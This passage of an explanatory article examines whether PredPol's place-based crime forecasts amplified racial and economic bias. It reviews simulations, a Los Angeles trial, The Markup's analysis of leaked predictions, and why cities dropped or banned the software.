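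The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were simulated. PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods with aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most scenarios with all crimes. Eight of the ten neighbourhoods that PredPol most often over-policed relative to their recorded crime were mainly white, including Canton and Mount Vernon. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most simulations. Changes in where residents reported crime could also redirect patrols during the year, so the bias sometimes shrank before growing in the other direction. The urn model cannot produce such reversals, because its crime rates never change.

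The main weakness of Semsar and colleagues' study is that it treated Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened. Their simulated officers could miss a recorded crime but could never find one that real officers had missed. If police had recorded a smaller proportion of crime in white neighbourhoods, some of the apparent over-policing there might have been proportionate to actual crime. The simulation can show how each method changes a given set of records, but not whether the original records were fair. It also gave every crime the same 40% chance of a citizen report, whatever the offence or neighbourhood.

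Semsar and colleagues, like Lum and Isaac, also assumed that patrols prevent no crime. Deterrence could reverse the loop. In the earlier example, cell A had 10 crimes and cell B had 9, and extra patrols raised A's record to 12. If those patrols also prevented three of A's 10 crimes, the 20% boost would apply to the remaining seven. A's record would then be 8.4, below B's 9, so the next forecast would send the patrols to B.

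## Whether the result holds for systems police have used

PredPol objected that the Oakland result did not apply to its product. In Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), MacDonald said the company used reports of crimes such as break-ins, robberies and assaults, not drug arrests. He argued that if most car thefts in a city happen in Black neighbourhoods, the data show where the victims are, and that those victims want more police nearby.

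Andrew Ferguson made a similar objection in *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* (The Appeal, 2018), calling the study "a hypothetical model". He agreed that forecasts based on drug arrests would be discriminatory. But he wrote that PredPol did not predict drug crime or use arrest data, and that Oakland did not use PredPol. He worried that readers were mistaking an experiment for a description of how Oakland's police worked.

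In The Appeal, Lum and Isaac repeated that all police records are uneven and gave evidence that governments wanted forecasts of drug crime. A contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, offered over $1.2 million for forecasts of several categories of crime. One category, street crime, included drugs, gambling and prostitution. Prizes went to teams led by Mohler and by the lead data scientist of HunchLab, a rival product. The town of Hamden, Connecticut, had asked PredPol and other vendors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime.

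Other evidence shows that at least one department used PredPol to forecast drug crime. In July 2012 Donnie Fowler, who was pitching the software to San Francisco's police, emailed a list of the crimes it predicted, which included "drug crime" (Techdirt, *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'*, 2013). The Markup later found nearly 9,600 predictions of drug offences for Piscataway, New Jersey. MacDonald replied that the company told police to leave out such offences but that each department made its own decisions. Ferguson had described the advice PredPol gave its customers, but some of them did not follow it.

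His point about arrests has little force against the Oakland study, which used crime reports. He was right that Oakland did not use PredPol. His objection is strongest on the size of the effect, because Oakland's drug records are a poor guide to burglary, which victims usually report. Citizen reports also weakened the feedback in Ensign and colleagues' urn model.

### When victims supply the data

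*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) uses a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia, to test how uneven reporting affects forecasts based only on victims' reports. They chose Bogotá because its chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police, and publishes the results for each of 19 districts, while the equivalent US survey does not provide such local figures.

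The simulation had three steps:

1. Akpinar and her colleagues generated six years of artificial crimes, matching each district's surveyed rate of victimisation.
2. They made a second set of records by randomly removing crimes according to the district's reporting rate. If 13% of victims in a district reported crimes, about 13% of its crimes stayed in the records.
3. They trained a model similar to PredPol's on each set. Every day for 189 days, each model targeted the 50 cells with the most predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city.

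They repeated the process 50 times. The model trained on all crimes targeted about the right number of cells in every district, but the one trained on reported crimes did not. Two districts show the difference:

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims of crime in half a year | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who told the police | 13% | 28% |
| Reporting victims per 100 residents | 2.3 | 3.6 |
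| Targeted cells, as a share of the correct number | 20% | 126% |

The third row is the product of the first two. Usaquén has about 1.4 times as many victims per resident as Kennedy, but only about two thirds as many report the crime to police. The model therefore moved patrols from Usaquén, where crime was more common, to places where victims were more likely to report it. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another low-reporting district, a cell needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model would target it.

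Akpinar and her colleagues tried to correct for underreporting by dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate. This made the number of targeted cells in each district roughly correct, but the model often chose the wrong cells. The correction scales every prediction in a district by the same amount, so it doesn't account for differences between cells in the share of crimes missing from the records. Correcting each cell would require a separate survey of each small area.

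A much simpler model, a weighted average of past crimes in each cell, made similar errors. This supports Lum's view that the problem is not limited to PredPol's algorithm. But the errors in Bogotá did not consistently harm poorer districts. Usaquén, one of the city's wealthiest districts, received too few patrols. Kennedy, a working- and lower-class district, received too many. The survey had no data on race.

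Uneven reporting could therefore leave a minority neighbourhood with too few patrols or too many. In Milwaukee, 911 calls fell by about 22,200 after police beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, according to research Isaac cites. Akpinar and her colleagues note that the fall was especially large in Black neighbourhoods. In a model trained on those calls, the loss of trust would have looked like a fall in crime. In other US research they cite, however, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both victim and attacker were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

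Police, as well as victims, decide what enters the records. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from white working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime.

The Bogotá simulation leaves out any effect of patrols on crime or on people's willingness to report it, so its errors come entirely from the original reports and not from a feedback loop. It shows that PredPol's reliance on victims' reports did not guarantee accurate forecasts, but it cannot measure how inaccurate the forecasts were in any US city.

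### The Los Angeles trial

Brantingham and colleagues examined arrests during a randomised trial in the Los Angeles Police Department's Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest divisions. Brantingham was PredPol's chief of research and development, according to Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, and Mohler, one of his co-authors, was a co-founder of the company.

The trial ran at different times in the three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a police analyst separately chose 20 boxes to target burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps at random, without knowing whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it, and patrolled the boxes when they had time.

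Across the three divisions as a whole, the ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's. The p-value was 0.70, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 70% of the time if the choice of map had no effect. The total number of arrests was also similar. Within the boxes, however, there were many more arrests on the algorithm's days:

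| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

(The North Hollywood figures adjust for the smaller number of algorithm days there.)

The algorithm's boxes contained two to three times as many recorded crimes as the analysts' boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were significantly lower in Foothill and about the same in the other two divisions. Brantingham and his colleagues concluded that arrests had risen because the algorithm was better at finding crime. But their calculation relies on police records. If patrols found extra crimes in the boxes, those crimes would increase both the arrest count and the crime count it was compared with.

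Across the three divisions, police arrested 182 Black people inside the boxes on the algorithm's days, compared with 82 on the analysts' days. The figures were 112 and 67 for Latino people, and 32 and 20 for white people. The ethnic mix still did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), but with so few white arrestees the test could easily miss a moderate difference. Outside the boxes, arrests were lower on the algorithm's days, and police arrested slightly fewer Black people overall on those days (2,164) than on the analysts' (2,245). The algorithm seems to have concentrated arrests inside the boxes without increasing their total number.

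The trial compared the algorithm with existing practice, so an algorithm that sent too many officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods would have passed if analysts were already doing the same. Brantingham and his colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased.

The trial also did not measure stops and searches. Arrests made up only about 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public, so other contacts could have changed without much effect on the arrest figures. Brantingham and his colleagues thought it unlikely that stops had risen while arrests had not, but they also raised the possibility that officers become more suspicious of people in a box because a forecast has marked it. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, told Oakland North that an officer sent somewhere by a computer may feel obliged to find something wrong there.

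The design was also unsuited to detecting long-term feedback. Officers switched between the two kinds of map from day to day, and any crime they recorded could influence both the algorithm's later forecasts and the analysts' later choices. Feedback could therefore have distorted both maps without creating a difference between them. A better test would use the algorithm's maps in some areas and the analysts' maps in others for several years, and keep the two groups' crime records separate.

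In a Pittsburgh experiment, officers made only four arrests during 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots, according to Akpinar and colleagues, and serious violent crime there fell by 24% to 34%. This gives some reason to expect weak feedback from arrests, because patrols that rarely lead to an arrest add few arrests to the data for the next forecast, though officers may still record other incidents. Lum and Isaac's assumption that targeted patrols find 20% more crime is more plausible for drug possession than for the crimes in these trials.

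### PredPol's actual predictions

In 2021 The Markup published the first independent analysis of predictions that PredPol had sent to US police departments. The technology site Gizmodo had found the files in unsecured online storage. The journalists kept only predictions for US police agencies that had used the software for at least six months. This left 5.9 million predictions made between 2018 and 2021 for 38 jurisdictions.

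They compared the predictions with census data for block groups, which usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. In 32 of the 38 jurisdictions, Black or Latino residents made up a larger share of the most-targeted block groups than of the whole jurisdiction. Households earning less than $45,000 were overrepresented in those block groups in 27 jurisdictions, while white residents were overrepresented in only eight.

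The correlation between the number of predictions and a group's share of residents was often weak. On a scale from −1 to 1, the median was 0.16 for Black people, 0.14 for Latinos and −0.26 for white people. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions were for car parks and other commercial sites in affluent, white areas.

Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so analyzing them could have hidden who lived in the targeted places. The Markup therefore looked at individual city blocks in 135 block groups whose populations had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of those block groups, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block nearby, so using the larger areas had, if anything, understated the disparity.

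MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that Jacksonville, Texas, had accidentally created duplicate predictions and that the files included test reports for departments that had stopped using the software. The Markup had removed predictions from outside each department's confirmed dates of use but kept Jacksonville's because police had received them. MacDonald attributed the disparity to people in the targeted areas reporting more crime.

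The Markup could not rule this out, because it had no independent measure of crime. Its analysis shows that Black, Latino and poorer residents often lived where PredPol recommended more patrols, but not that those places received more predictions than their actual crime warranted. Lum and Isaac had tried to show that for Oakland by comparing predictions with the drug survey.

PredPol's own researchers had found a similar disparity. In a 2018 study led by one of the company's founders, the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the algorithm somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company had not adopted the change because it would "reduce the protection" given to the neighbourhoods with the most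 victims.

A disparity in predictions matters less if officers ignore them. Plainfield, New Jersey, recorded officers responding to fewer than 2% of its predictions, although its records may be incomplete. The Markup found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the 11 jurisdictions that supplied arrest data. Most departments refused to release data on how officers used the software, so nobody could check whether a prediction led to a patrol and the patrol to a new police record.

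### Who answers for a forecast

Lum and Isaac also argued that predictive software makes police chiefs less accountable. Departments had long used human analysts to allocate patrols, often with the same data and similarly unequal results. But the public could expect a chief to justify those decisions. They wrote that software presented as scientific and race-neutral shifts responsibility to a system few people understand and "lends unwarranted legitimacy to biased policing strategies".

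PredPol and its customers sometimes passed responsibility to each other. Brantingham told Motherboard that the company only supplied predictions and should not tell officers what to do with them. MacDonald left the choice of crimes to police departments. A police spokesman in Richmond, California, defended the software as colour-blind because it gave officers only places to go. Each statement may be true, but they leave open who should check whether the resulting patrols are fair.

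Software can also make decisions easier to examine. The Markup could analyse millions of PredPol's recommendations because the software had stored each one with a date, time and location. An analyst's judgement may leave no such record. But the journalists got the data through a security lapse, and PredPol then locked the files. Police departments would have to publish such records for the public to benefit from them.

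### Why cities stopped

Oakland's police decided against PredPol 18 months before Lum and Isaac's article came out. Tim Birch, the department's head of research and planning, had persuaded the mayor to set aside money for it in January 2015. Paul Figueroa, then assistant chief, warned that the software could lead to extra scrutiny of certain neighbourhoods and damage public trust. According to Motherboard, Birch came to agree and withdrew the funding request in April 2015.

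The money nevertheless stayed in the budget. The Appeal gives the amount as $158,400 over two years. In November 2016, Oakland North reported that the city still had $75,000 allocated and had not decided whether to buy the software. The police did not announce the cancellation until the end of December, according to *PredPol Software Purchase Canceled* (2017), a press release from Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group that had objected to the software in June 2015.

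Lum and Isaac later wrote that studies such as theirs had substantiated the department's concerns about minority neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than saying their study caused the decision, and in Birch's account the study played no part in the decision.

Other departments mostly complained that PredPol did not help them. Richmond ended its contract in early 2016 because it found no measurable effect on crime. Of the 13 agencies that answered The Markup's questions, 11 had stopped using the software, and Piscataway's police chief called it "a useless tool". Only officials in Elgin, Illinois, expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities.

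The Los Angeles Police Department dropped PredPol in April 2020. BuzzFeed News reported that the department's chief blamed the financial effects of COVID-19, while the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited years of community organising. The department had also struggled to show that the software worked. A 2019 review found its data on the time officers spent in targeted areas too vague, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. In *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*, Bhuiyan (2021) wrote that a new data-driven policing effort in the city shared many of the old programmes' flaws.

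Some cities went further and banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz began a pilot in 2011, suspended predictive policing in 2017 and banned it in 2020. Oakland's council voted unanimously for a ban in January 2021, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers.

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the company would close at the end of that year and that SoundThinking, the maker of the ShotSpotter gunshot detector, had hired its engineers. As EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out, SoundThinking had already bought HunchLab, another place-based forecasting system, in 2018. Place-based forecasting therefore remained on the market after PredPol closed.

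Semsar and colleagues simulated patrols in Baltimore, while *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) used machine learning to check police records themselves. Its method compares how crimes are reported in areas with otherwise similar patterns and flags the areas that stand out, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.
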